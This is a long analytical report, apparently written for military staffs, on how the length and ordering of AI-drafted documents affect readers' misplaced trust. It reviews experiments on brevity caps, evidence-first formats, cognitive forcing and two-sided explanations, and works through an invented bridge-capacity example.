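| Share of drafts that are right | Ratio of costs at which the cap breaks even |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

As models improve, it becomes harder to justify making readers doubt everything they write. But the staff partly control how much work it takes to reject a right draft. If rejecting a bridge estimate means a ten-minute call to the engineers, accepting a wrong estimate may easily do more than 99 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, because it could put a tank in the river. If rejecting a draft means rewriting a 20-page document from nothing, accepting a wrong one may not do even 9 times as much harm.

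The formula assumes that the cap lowers both acceptance rates equally. If it doesn't, we multiply the break-even ratio by the fall for right drafts divided by the fall for wrong ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw an answer without its explanation agreed less often with both right answers (by 11 points) and wrong ones (by 4.6 points). At 90 per cent accuracy, that would raise the break-even ratio from 9 to about 21.5. Dropping the whole explanation is a harsher cap than most staffs would choose, but it shows that a cap can reduce trust in right answers more than trust in wrong ones. In Friedman and colleagues' small study, very short outputs did worse still, because readers accepted fewer correct outputs and also caught fewer errors.

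The formula also assumes that the shorter draft is as accurate as the longer one. A small drop in accuracy can cancel the benefit of a fairly large drop in the share of drafts that readers accept. Suppose readers accept 80 per cent of all drafts, right or wrong, and a cap reduces this to 70 per cent. If 10 in every 100 drafts are wrong, the number of wrong drafts accepted falls from eight to seven. But if the cap also lowers the drafts' accuracy from 90 per cent to 88.6 per cent, the number rises back to about eight.

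### Does a brief answer contain more errors?

Correcting a question's false premise takes more words than answering the question as asked. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models on questions drawn partly from satire and ironic forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. There was no such plan, but one answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two countries' leaders.

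The researchers gave the models either neutral instructions or instructions such as "Answer the question briefly", each in several wordings. In 11 of the 17 models, asking for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation, by up to 20 per cent. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers by majority vote, and the researchers checked about 100 verdicts by hand.

Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the result to lack of space. A model has to point out the false premise, explain the mistake and give the right information, and it can't do all three in a few words. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A model might also treat "briefly" as a sign that the user wants an answer without an argument.

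Staff questions can contain false premises too. If an officer asks which bridge the enemy's second brigade will use, and there is no second brigade, a model limited to one line may simply name a bridge. Champion's earthquake prompt carries a similar risk because it asks the model to highlight gaps in the disaster response. If the news reports describe no serious gaps, a bulleted list on a small card leaves little room to say so.

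The best evidence on the other side is Hakim's *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026). He gave 31 models 1,485 test problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then asked seven of the models to answer those problems in under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The four large models' accuracy rose from about 40 to 66 per cent. Hakim concludes that answering at length had been causing large models to make mistakes.

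The 26-point gain is probably smaller than it looks. Hakim chose the problems because large models did badly on them under the ordinary prompt, so almost any change of prompt could have raised their scores. The problems also make up only 7.7 per cent of the full set, so the gain comes to about 2 points overall. He didn't test the short prompt on the remaining problems, and if it lowered the large models' scores there by a little over 2 points, it would cancel the gain.

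Brevity also didn't help on every task. On reading comprehension, the small models' lead over the large ones grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that the extra words helped because these problems require a model to connect facts from several sentences. An intelligence summary that combines several reports looks more like this task than like a school mathematics problem.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* reports a large effect in the opposite direction. When the researchers asked two models for longer, structured answers, the share of answers containing false claims fell from 83.6 to 12.3 per cent for one and from 72.8 to 14.8 per cent for the other. Length alone is unlikely to explain a fall of this size. The prompt also imposed a structure and may have led the models to make different claims, and the answers were judged by another model, GPT-5 mini, using only its own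 knowledge. The researchers call their interpretation provisional.

Quality scores for shorter answers can depend on which model grades them. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical assistant whose developers capped its answers at 3,000 characters, which cut the average length from 4,383 to 2,789. GPT-5.4 then scored the answers 1.06 points higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them 1.86 points lower. The developers attribute the GPT-5.4 increase mainly to a length penalty in the scoring, so it is weak evidence that the medical advice improved. They suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers down for lacking some of the removed content. A military unit that asks a model to compare short and long drafts could also get a result that depends on the model it uses.

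*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones in some tests. Work on verbosity compensation suggests that models ramble when they are uncertain. If so, a length cap would remove the rambling but not the uncertainty, and readers would lose a clue to which drafts are doubtful because all of them would be one page long.

### What summaries leave out

A summary can be wrong even when each of its facts appears in the source, because it may leave out the words that limit those facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 machine summaries of scientific texts with the originals in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They looked for three ways of widening a claim, which the table illustrates with military examples.

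| Change | The report | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the quantity or group | "Three of the five trucks we saw were empty" | "Enemy trucks are empty" |
| Moving from past to present | "The patrol found no mines on the track on Tuesday" | "The track has no mines" |
| Turning a finding into advice | "Two convoys used the track safely" | "Convoys should use the track" |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by experts who write for doctors. The odds of containing a widened claim were nearly five times as high for the machine summaries. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how broad their claims were, so a writer can shorten a text without widening its claims.

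Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a widened claim compared with a plain request. With DeepSeek, the excess of widened claims over the original abstracts rose from 26 to 67 percentage points. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Summaries from the three Claude models they tested didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the fault isn't common to all language models. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. They also didn't vary the length of the summaries, so the study can't show how much a tighter limit would add to the problem.

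The third change is awkward for military writing because BLUF requires it. A commander wants to know whether to use the track, and a model that follows the format will produce a recommendation even if its sources contain only observations. The short form then hides the step from "two convoys were safe" to "convoys should go", which a careful staff officer takes herself and can defend.

A capped document may also grow again when someone passes it to another model. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) tested this by having several models rewrite doctors' replies to patients to make them more sympathetic. Rewrites of replies under 200 characters contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts as the originals, while rewrites of replies over 600 characters contained about the same number. For most models, rewrites of the short replies were also 12 to 23 points less faithful to the original than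 rewrites of the long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception and stayed accurate at every length.

The models seem to have treated short texts as incomplete. If a headquarters uses a model to expand a three-line summary into its own longer report, the model may fill the gaps with plausible detail. The next reader would have no way to know that the detail didn't come from the unit in the field.

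### Limiting the text but not the reasoning

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the user may see only the answer. A 200-word limit on the answer needn't stop such a model from comparing reports or checking its arithmetic first. Older models without a trace reasoned in the answer itself, so the limit applied to their reasoning too.

This makes the older evidence hard to apply. In Hakim's experiment, a 50-word limit also restricted the models' reasoning. When he asked for the answer alone, accuracy fell for models of both sizes, which he takes to mean that some reasoning helps. The first round of *Phare* may not apply well either, because its developers added reasoning models only in the second version (Berenstein, 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*). A reasoning model that has already spotted a false premise in its trace might be able to reject it in six words.

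*MA-Bench* suggests that limits on reasoning and on document length are largely separate in the newest models. It ran GPT-6 Astra under the same length cap at low, medium and high settings, presumably for reasoning effort. The typical brief was 2,260 words at the lowest setting and 2,375 at the highest.

An officer who wants a short draft should therefore limit the document's length and leave the reasoning setting alone. She could also ask for a full draft first and a short version second, and file the full one so that the section chiefs can check the short version against it for missing qualifications.

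### Will people check a shorter draft?

Supporters of short documents can reply that experiments on length miss the main benefit, which is that a commander will read all of a one-page document and her staff will have time to check it. The Army's course for sergeants teaches the first half of this argument, that longer papers cause readers to lose interest.

A length cap could help readers tell true claims from false ones, although the experiments on confidence didn't find this effect. If a staff officer has 20 minutes and needs four to trace a claim to its source, she can check five claims. If she picks them at random and the draft contains one false claim, she has an 83 per cent chance of finding it among six claims, but only a 12.5 per cent chance among 40.

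This works only if the error is in one of the six remaining claims. If the conclusion depends on an assumption that the cap removed, she could check everything on the page and still miss the mistake. It also works only if she spends the 20 minutes checking. Champion's imaginary staff officer takes the machine's summary and slide, "spot-checks" them, makes a few small edits and is ready to leave by 6.15 in the evening. Champion tells officers to validate the output before publication, but in his example he presents the time saved as time to go home.

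The evidence that brevity leads to checking is weak. The Army's warning about lost interest is advice from experience, and it concerns reading, which is easier than checking. The finding that naval officers read high-impact memos faster also concerns only reading. Other findings suggest that brevity does not lead to checking, since very few people opened the sources behind Google's short AI summaries, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened no sources. A short draft gives people time to check it, but they may not do so unless ordered to.

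### What a cap should spare

A cap that counts every word equally encourages a model to drop whatever makes its conclusion look less tidy. A better instruction would set a limit for the main text and exempt a few things from it:

- any fact that could overturn the conclusion, with its source and date
- the strongest evidence on the other side
- the numbers, times and places that limit a claim, such as "on Tuesday" or "three of the five"
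- assumptions that nobody has confirmed
- a warning that the question rests on a mistake, or that the sources don't answer it

The exemptions alone could fill a page in a complicated estimate. The Army's own solution, a short cover document with enclosures, would then be better than a strict limit, provided the commander can see from the cover which enclosure contains the objection.

The words to cut are those that add only confidence, such as assurances that the review was comprehensive, repeated conclusions, and reasons that no reader could test. In the earlier bridge example, the padded version took 19 words to say that the bridge would carry the tanks. A ten-word version, "Bridge limit 60 tonnes (engineers, 4 March). Tanks weigh 67", shows that they can't cross.

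## Does putting the evidence first reduce misplaced trust?

Putting the evidence first probably reduces misplaced trust if readers have to weigh it before they see the machine's answer, or if the evidence covers more than one possible answer. Simply moving the evidence above the conclusion on the same page has much less support. The best-supported format shows the evidence for every option and makes no recommendation. In a 2024 experiment in which members of the public judged house prices, this format cut agreement with the machine's wrong answers from 74 to 53 per cent, and agreement with its right answers from 82 to 76 per cent. None of the experiments tested officers; the others used veterinary radiologists and online volunteers.

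### The order of writing and the order of reading

A staff can have a model write its evidence and conclusion in one order and present them to readers in another. The order of writing can affect whether the conclusion is right, but changing the order for readers can only affect whether they believe it.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If an officer tells a model without a reasoning trace to start with the bottom line, it has to write a conclusion such as "The enemy will attack in the north" before it has written anything about bridging equipment or fuel trucks. It has processed the reports in its prompt, but it has had no chance to compare them step by step. Everything it writes next depends partly on that first sentence, so the reasons it gives may only justify a guess. In Hakim's experiment, accuracy fell when he asked models for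 an answer with no reasoning.

This problem is smaller with models that write a reasoning trace before the visible answer. Such a model can compare the reports in its trace and then put the conclusion at the top of the page, so BLUF changes only what the reader sees first. If a model has no trace, an officer can get much the same benefit by asking for the reasoning first and then moving the conclusion to the top herself.

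The opposite edit is riskier. If a model answers first and someone then moves its evidence to the top, it will look as if the model based its conclusion on that evidence.

Even a trace may not show how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 that found only a loose link between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is. They also cite work in which traces didn't faithfully describe what the model had done. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace, not the trace itself.

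Readers can't easily tell a record of the reasoning from a later justification. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to answer science and mathematics problems. Some participants saw its reasoning trace, while others saw an explanation that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards to defend the answer. In 56.5 per cent of cases, participants said the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83 per cent for the explanation.

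### Five formats for the reader

The table lists five ways to put evidence before a machine's conclusion or in place of it, ordered roughly from least to most work for the reader.

| Format | What the reader does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence above the conclusion | Reads down the page | Mostly inferred |
| Conclusion hidden until opened | Asks or waits for the answer | Tested, with less reliance on wrong advice |
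| Own judgment first | Writes down an answer, then sees the machine's | Tested on 19 specialists |
| Evidence with no recommendation | Works out the answer from evidence on each option | Tested on 302 members of the public |
| Arguments for and against | Weighs two opposing cases | Tested on 25 people per format |

### Evidence above the conclusion

Putting the evidence first is the easiest change, because the staff only has to move one paragraph. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) came close to testing it in *Why Would You Suggest That?* They asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with help from an AI assistant. In some responses the model explained its reasoning and then gave a headline, and in others it gave the headline first. The experiment therefore changed both the order in which the model wrote the text and the order in which people read it.

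When participants rated each response separately, they trusted the different kinds about equally. Their average trust rating was close to 4 out of 5, even when the researchers had told the model to explain itself falsely.

Differences appeared when participants ranked the responses side by side. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people trusted a headline more when the justification came after it, but in one of their three sets of rankings, chance could easily explain the difference between the two orders (p = 0.53). Order also made no significant difference to how closely the models' headlines matched the originals.

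A headline has no single right answer, so the experiment can't show misplaced trust. But participants ranked the false explanations lower when they could compare them with honest ones, and not when they saw them alone. This suggests that an officer who asks for two drafts may notice a weakness she would miss if she saw only one.

The shopping experiment gives some indirect support for this format, since machine summaries had less influence when people read them after the reviews. But those summaries were separate from the reviews, and participants had to rate the product before moving on, whereas a commander with a one-page paper can read the last line first.

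### A conclusion the reader has to open

An on-screen document can hide its conclusion until the reader asks for it. Researchers call such designs "cognitive forcing" because they try to make people think before they take advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe several versions in *Towards the New XAI*, including one where the reader has to request the machine's answer and another where she has to wait 30 seconds for it.

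The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It found that cognitive forcing, which pushes people to think before accepting an AI's recommendation, significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation. It helped most for people who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition"), so an officer who wants a quick answer may benefit least from a format designed to slow her down.

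People also tended to prefer and trust the designs that helped them less. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think* reports that participants disliked the forcing designs, although these improved their performance when the simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions. Riva, quoted in the article, says professionals in medicine or law may put up with the extra effort because the stakes are high, but people doing routine work usually abandon such demanding systems. Staff officers do both high-stakes and routine work in a day.

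Readers can become less over-reliant on machine drafts without getting better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a 2022 post on the Columbia statistics blog, urges general caution about claims that a small nudge has a big effect.

Le and colleagues list extra time among the known drawbacks of cognitive forcing. A 30-second wait matters little in a decision briefing, but an officer who opened 40 drafts a day would spend 20 minutes waiting, and she might read something else during that time.

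### The reader's own judgment first

The strongest test on experts is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI tool's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their diagnoses. The tool was an image classifier, not a language model.

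The table compares the two groups. The accuracy figures cover only the findings that radiologists usually agree on, because the correct answers for those are the most reliable.

| | AI shown at once | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

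Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. There were so few participants that the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

The tool's flags give better evidence that the AI had more influence on radiologists who saw its findings at once than on those who judged first. The tool put a red triangle beside any finding it scored at 60 per cent or higher. Findings scored at 59 and 61 per cent should look much alike on an X-ray, so the triangle probably caused any sudden jump in diagnoses at 60 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that jump at 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI at once and 11 points for those who judged first.

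The influence was much weaker for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67 per cent of radiologists who saw the flag immediately reported the finding, compared with 65 per cent of those who made their own judgment first. For other findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have checked more carefully for conditions that could kill the dog. If officers do the same, recording a judgment first would help least with the questions they take most seriously.

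Judging first also has a drawback when the AI is more accurate than the reader, as it was here. Suppose the accuracy figures in the table are exact and the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 findings. Radiologists who judge first make 19 more mistakes on those 950 and 2 fewer on the other 50. Judging first is then worthwhile only if accepting a wrong AI finding does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

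The radiologists seldom changed a diagnosis once they had written it down. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgments, and about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Similarly, a commander who writes "south" before opening a draft with the correct answer, "north", may dismiss the draft without asking the intelligence section to explain it.

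The radiologists took almost the same time on average with either format, at 189 seconds per X-ray when the AI appeared at once and 191 when it came second. However, individuals' times ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily miss a real difference.

Results from members of the public are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues review three earlier experiments that asked people to judge before seeing the advice. One found slight gains in performance, one found no difference, and the one by Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice.

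### Fewer errors accepted, or the right ones?

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the experiment in which online volunteers predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Some volunteers saw an AI's prediction along with the case, and others made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or AUC.

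Guo and colleagues split people's mistakes into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose an officer and a model give different answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and the model is right on six. An ideal reader would accept the model's answers on those six and the officer's on the other four, and would get all ten right.

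| What the officer does | Right answers | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model on the right six | 10 | None |
| Follows the model nine times, including all six on which it is right | 7 | Reliance |
| Follows the model six times, but on two of the wrong cases | 6 | Discrimination |

In the last row, the officer follows the model exactly as often as she should but still does worst. She would have got the same score by following it every time.

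The reanalysis found that people who judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. They followed the AI at a more sensible rate, but didn't get better at choosing when to follow it. This matches the pattern among the radiologists, who agreed less with the AI in general. It also explains why the original comparison showed so little, since an improvement in one kind of loss can offset a worsening in the other when both are combined in a single accuracy score.

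Recording a judgment first therefore mainly protects a staff against deferring to a machine too readily. An officer who doesn't know the bridge's limit won't learn it by writing down a guess.

### Evidence with no recommendation

Le and colleagues tested a format that leaves out the conclusion. They asked 302 people to decide whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. An AI had also made a prediction for each house and was right about six of the 12.

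The researchers measured how strongly each fact supported each price. The measure, called the weight of evidence, is

log [ P(fact | this price) / P(fact | another price) ].

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the one for a draft's length. In the northern attack example, suppose fuel trucks move south before 60 per cent of southern attacks and 30 per cent of others. The ratio for "south" is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the trucks' movement is evidence for a southern attack. A fact that is equally likely either way has a weight of zero.

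One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction.

| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
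| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

When people saw evidence for every option instead of a recommendation, their agreement with wrong answers fell by about 21 points and their agreement with right answers fell by about 7. They became much better at telling the two apart, not just more doubtful. Their stated probabilities were also slightly more accurate, and the added time was negligible.

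The break-even formula for length caps also applies here. For a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, this format is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

In the middle column, people who saw evidence for a hidden answer disagreed with 41 per cent of the AI's right answers. In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their choices. Those with evidence for a hidden answer often ignored it and judged from the facts about the house, apparently because they couldn't tell which answer it supported. A draft that hides its conclusion at first should therefore lay out the evidence for each course of action, not only the one it will recommend.

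The agreement figures need careful interpretation. Two groups never saw the AI's answer, so they could agree with it only by reaching the same answer themselves. Some agreement is also due to chance, because there were three prices to choose from. Most adults have views about house prices, while few officers have an independent view of an enemy's fuel supply.

### Arguments for and against the answer

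The last format keeps the machine's answer but adds the case against it. Palod and colleagues tested it in May 2026, in the experiment that used DeepSeek R1. They gave high school graduates problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, because they wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves. A commander reading a specialist's estimate is in roughly the same position.

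Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each format. Some saw only the answer, and some also saw the reasoning trace or a summary of it. Others saw an explanation that defended the answer, or one that gave reasons it might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

| What came with the answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer | Difference (points) |
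|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusions that traces and one-sided explanations raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Traces did as well as two-sided explanations on the difference in the last column, and both formats had an overall accuracy of 60.4 per cent.

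The two-sided format had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. It and the summary of the trace were the only formats that improved both figures. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The fall from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent is about 7 points, roughly the same as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

If we take the figures at face value, the choice between traces and two-sided arguments depends on how accurate the model is. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, readers of two-sided arguments would accept about 0.7 fewer wrong answers per 100 answers than readers of traces, but would reject about 6.6 more right ones. Two-sided arguments would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

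The benefit also depended on what people knew. Participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 64 per cent of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47 per cent with the answer alone. Those who said they already knew the solution did worse with two-sided arguments, judging 62 per cent correctly compared with 80 per cent with the answer alone. These groups were small, but the result makes sense. An engineer who knows the bridge has little to gain from a model's list of possible objections and might abandon a correct view because of it.

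In one of the published examples, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the model still had to give reasons why the answer might be wrong. It wrote that someone could misapply a symmetry rule or make an error in the integration, objections that would fit almost any calculus problem. A machine-drafted case against a bridge crossing could likewise include the objection that the engineers' report may be out of date, which is true of every report. A reader has to be able to tell such generic objections from a specific, more serious one, such as that the bridge's limit is 60 tonnes and the tanks weigh 67.

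Traces that were hard to follow sometimes helped participants judge the answers. Participants judged 67 per cent of answers correctly when they found the trace unhelpful and 56 per cent when they found it helpful, and their acceptance rates were 36 and 87 per cent respectively. An editor who tidies a muddled machine draft may remove a sign that something is wrong with it.

The researchers limited each side of the argument to 250 words, so reading the case against adds only about a minute at ordinary speed.

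*LLM4Trust* (September 2026), a small study, is more favourable to ordinary explanations. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. Explanations can help when a model is good at the task, but these averages don't show what happened when the model was wrong.

### Evidence that nobody reads

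All five formats depend on the reader looking at the evidence. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how often people did. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each on any subject. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

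The researchers report that even random citations raised trust. This is because a random citation looked exactly like a real one until someone moved the mouse over its bracketed number to see the web address.

People checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10 per cent, and checking meant only moving the mouse to see the address. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. When people did check random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.6 and 7.7 out of 10), so the citations no longer increased trust. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

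Putting the evidence first reduces this problem, because a paragraph at the top of a page is harder to miss than a link, but it doesn't eliminate it. A commander who sees a page of grid references and unit names above the conclusion may assume that somebody has done the work and skip to the end. The format would then raise her trust just as the random citations did.

Having the reader record her own judgment first is the best safeguard against skipping to the recommendation, since she has to read something before she can answer. Presenting evidence without a recommendation works similarly, because she has no last line to skip to.

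### Evidence that the model chose

A reader who studies every piece of evidence can still go wrong if the selection is misleading. In the house-price experiment, the evidence for one house was entirely in favour of a medium price and strongly against a high one, but the true price was high. Le and colleagues report that all the participants who saw evidence for every option chose medium. A recommendation would have misled them too, but they might have been more suspicious of it than of a balanced-looking table.

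In that experiment, the weight of evidence was at least a number calculated from records of past sales, and anyone with the data could recompute it. A language model that drafts an intelligence summary chooses which reports to mention and how to describe them, and it may invent some or explain others away. When it calls a report a "strong indicator", there is no such calculation for a reader to repeat.

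Asking for both sides doesn't solve this. In the May 2026 experiment, one model wrote the cases for and against the answer, so any crucial fact it lacked would be missing from both. Similarly, the machine's output in the War College exercise never mentioned Taiwan. An officer can improve the balance of the page more by adding one item from her own sources to each column than by getting a longer list from the model.

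### The last thing on the page

Putting the evidence first also puts the conclusion last, where the belief-adjustment model predicts it may carry extra weight. A reader who has just worked through conflicting reports then meets a firm recommendation and can stop worrying about the conflict.

The experiments on machine advice give little sign that a conclusion has more influence when it comes last. In the shopping experiment, summaries had less influence when they came last, and the radiologists who saw the AI's results last hardly changed their diagnoses. But both groups had already recorded an opinion before they saw the machine's text, which may have protected them. The simplest evidence-first format, in which a commander reads straight down the page without recording an opinion, is therefore the most exposed to a strongly worded last line.

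The two-sided explanations in the May 2026 experiment may have benefited from the same effect. In the published example, the reasons against the answer come after the reasons for it. If readers give the most weight to the last item, some of the fall in acceptance of wrong answers could be due to the order of the arguments rather than the inclusion of both sides. Participants accepted 57.3 per cent of all answers both with two-sided explanations and with no explanation, so the objections didn't simply make them reject more answers overall. To separate the effects of order and balance, researchers would have to show half of the readers the objections first.

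## Which format suits which product, and how can a unit test it?

Most machine drafts should probably be short and put the bottom line up front (BLUF), with the strongest contrary evidence straight after the conclusion. Urgent reports should also include the original message, and recommendations that commit forces should show the evidence for each option. These judgments rest on indirect evidence, but a headquarters could compare two formats itself with about 62 readers, or about 29 if every reader sees both.

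### One wrong summary in four formats

The following example is invented. A brigade wants to send tanks weighing 60 tonnes each across Bridge 7. Engineers inspected the bridge on 12 May and reported a limit of 40 tonnes, but an old road survey gives 60. A language model reads both documents and relies on the wrong one. Here is its summary in four formats:

- **BLUF and long.** "Bridge 7 will bear 60-tonne vehicles, so the tank company can use the northern route. This assessment follows a comprehensive review of all available reporting. Bridge 7 is a two-span concrete structure on a main road, with a roadway seven metres wide. The road survey of 2019 rates it at 60 tonnes, and heavy lorries crossed it daily until April. The approaches are firm and dry. Engineers inspected both spans on 12 May, found cracks in the east pier and gave a limit of 40 tonnes. The banks are steep, and the nearest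 alternative crossing is 18 kilometres south. Overall, Bridge 7 offers a reliable crossing for the company and supports the planned timeline."
- **BLUF and capped.** "Bridge 7 will bear 60-tonne vehicles, so the tank company can use the northern route. Sources: road survey, 2019; engineer report, 12 May."
- **Evidence first.** "Engineers inspected Bridge 7 on 12 May, found cracks in the east pier and gave a limit of 40 tonnes. The road survey of 2019 rates it at 60 tonnes, and heavy lorries crossed it daily until April. Bridge 7 will bear 60-tonne vehicles, so the tank company can use the northern route."
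- **BLUF, then the strongest contrary evidence.** "Bridge 7 will bear 60-tonne vehicles, so the tank company can use the northern route. Strongest evidence against: engineers found cracks in the east pier on 12 May and gave a limit of 40 tonnes. Evidence for: the road survey of 2019 rates it at 60 tonnes."

| Format | Words | Reading time at 240 words a minute | Where a reader could catch the error |
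|---|---|---|---|
| BLUF and long | 114 | 29 seconds | In the sixth of eight sentences, between the dry approaches and the steep banks |
| BLUF and capped | 23 | 6 seconds | Only in the engineers' report itself |
| Evidence first | 53 | 13 seconds | In the first sentence, which conflicts with the last |
| BLUF, then contrary evidence | 47 | 12 seconds | In the second sentence |

The long version contains the fact that shows it is wrong, but a reader has to read 86 words to find it, and the last sentence then reassures her. The capped version is the quickest to read, but its error is the hardest to spot. A suspicious reader could check the source it cites, though few readers in the earlier experiments opened a source.

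The last two versions work because the model reported the 40-tonne limit and then drew the wrong conclusion. If it had misread the engineers' "40" as "60", every version would give 60 tonnes throughout, and the line for contrary evidence might hold only a generic doubt, such as the age of the road survey. Reordering sentences can't expose this kind of mistake. A staff could guard against it by having a person or ordinary software copy the key sentence from the engineers' report into the summary word for word.

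### What official guidance covers

US guidance on machine drafts mostly concerns checking and leaves the layout to the user. The Department of the Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (June 2024) told soldiers to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and to label any document that contains machine text. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) requires users to verify output before official use and holds them accountable for the product.

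Pharathikoune's *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness*, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned published in February 2025, gives more practical advice. It tells staffs to have a subject matter expert validate every response and to specify in the prompt what output they want. It doesn't recommend a length or an order for that output. No official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover where the conclusion of a machine draft should go.

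Longer drafts take longer to verify. Lawrence reports that Creed, the Army's doctrine director, promised that people would check the accuracy of every line a model produces. For Bridge 7, that means checking two sentences in the capped version and eight in the long one.

Intelligence agencies have more detailed rules, but these cover references. In December 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a standard for citing open sources, including AI services, as Federal News Network reported. An older directive, ODNI's *ICD 206*, makes references optional when they only give background and don't support a specific part of the analysis. A staff could borrow that distinction and require references only for sources that support a conclusion. It would cite the engineers' report beside the conclusion about whether the tanks can cross, but wouldn't have to cite a history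 of the road network.

The closest advice on presentation comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British study of how analysts should present ministers and senior officials with findings that come partly or wholly from AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned it from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, then ran a tabletop exercise on election security with 16 senior officials, using made-up outputs from a machine-learning classifier.

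Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. Any reader should be able to interpret the main product, and those who want more should be able to find details of the system's performance and limits, perhaps in an annex. They also recommend that experts offer short, optional briefings before high-stakes meetings. The exercise showed why one level of detail wouldn't suit everyone. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it, and one participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

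The officials were more cautious than the online volunteers in most of the experiments on machine answers. They thought AI findings could justify further investigation but not, by themselves, high-stakes action, and they wanted corroboration from sources a person could interpret. But they knew researchers were watching, and a scenario built around AI outputs may have made them warier than they would be with a routine summary.

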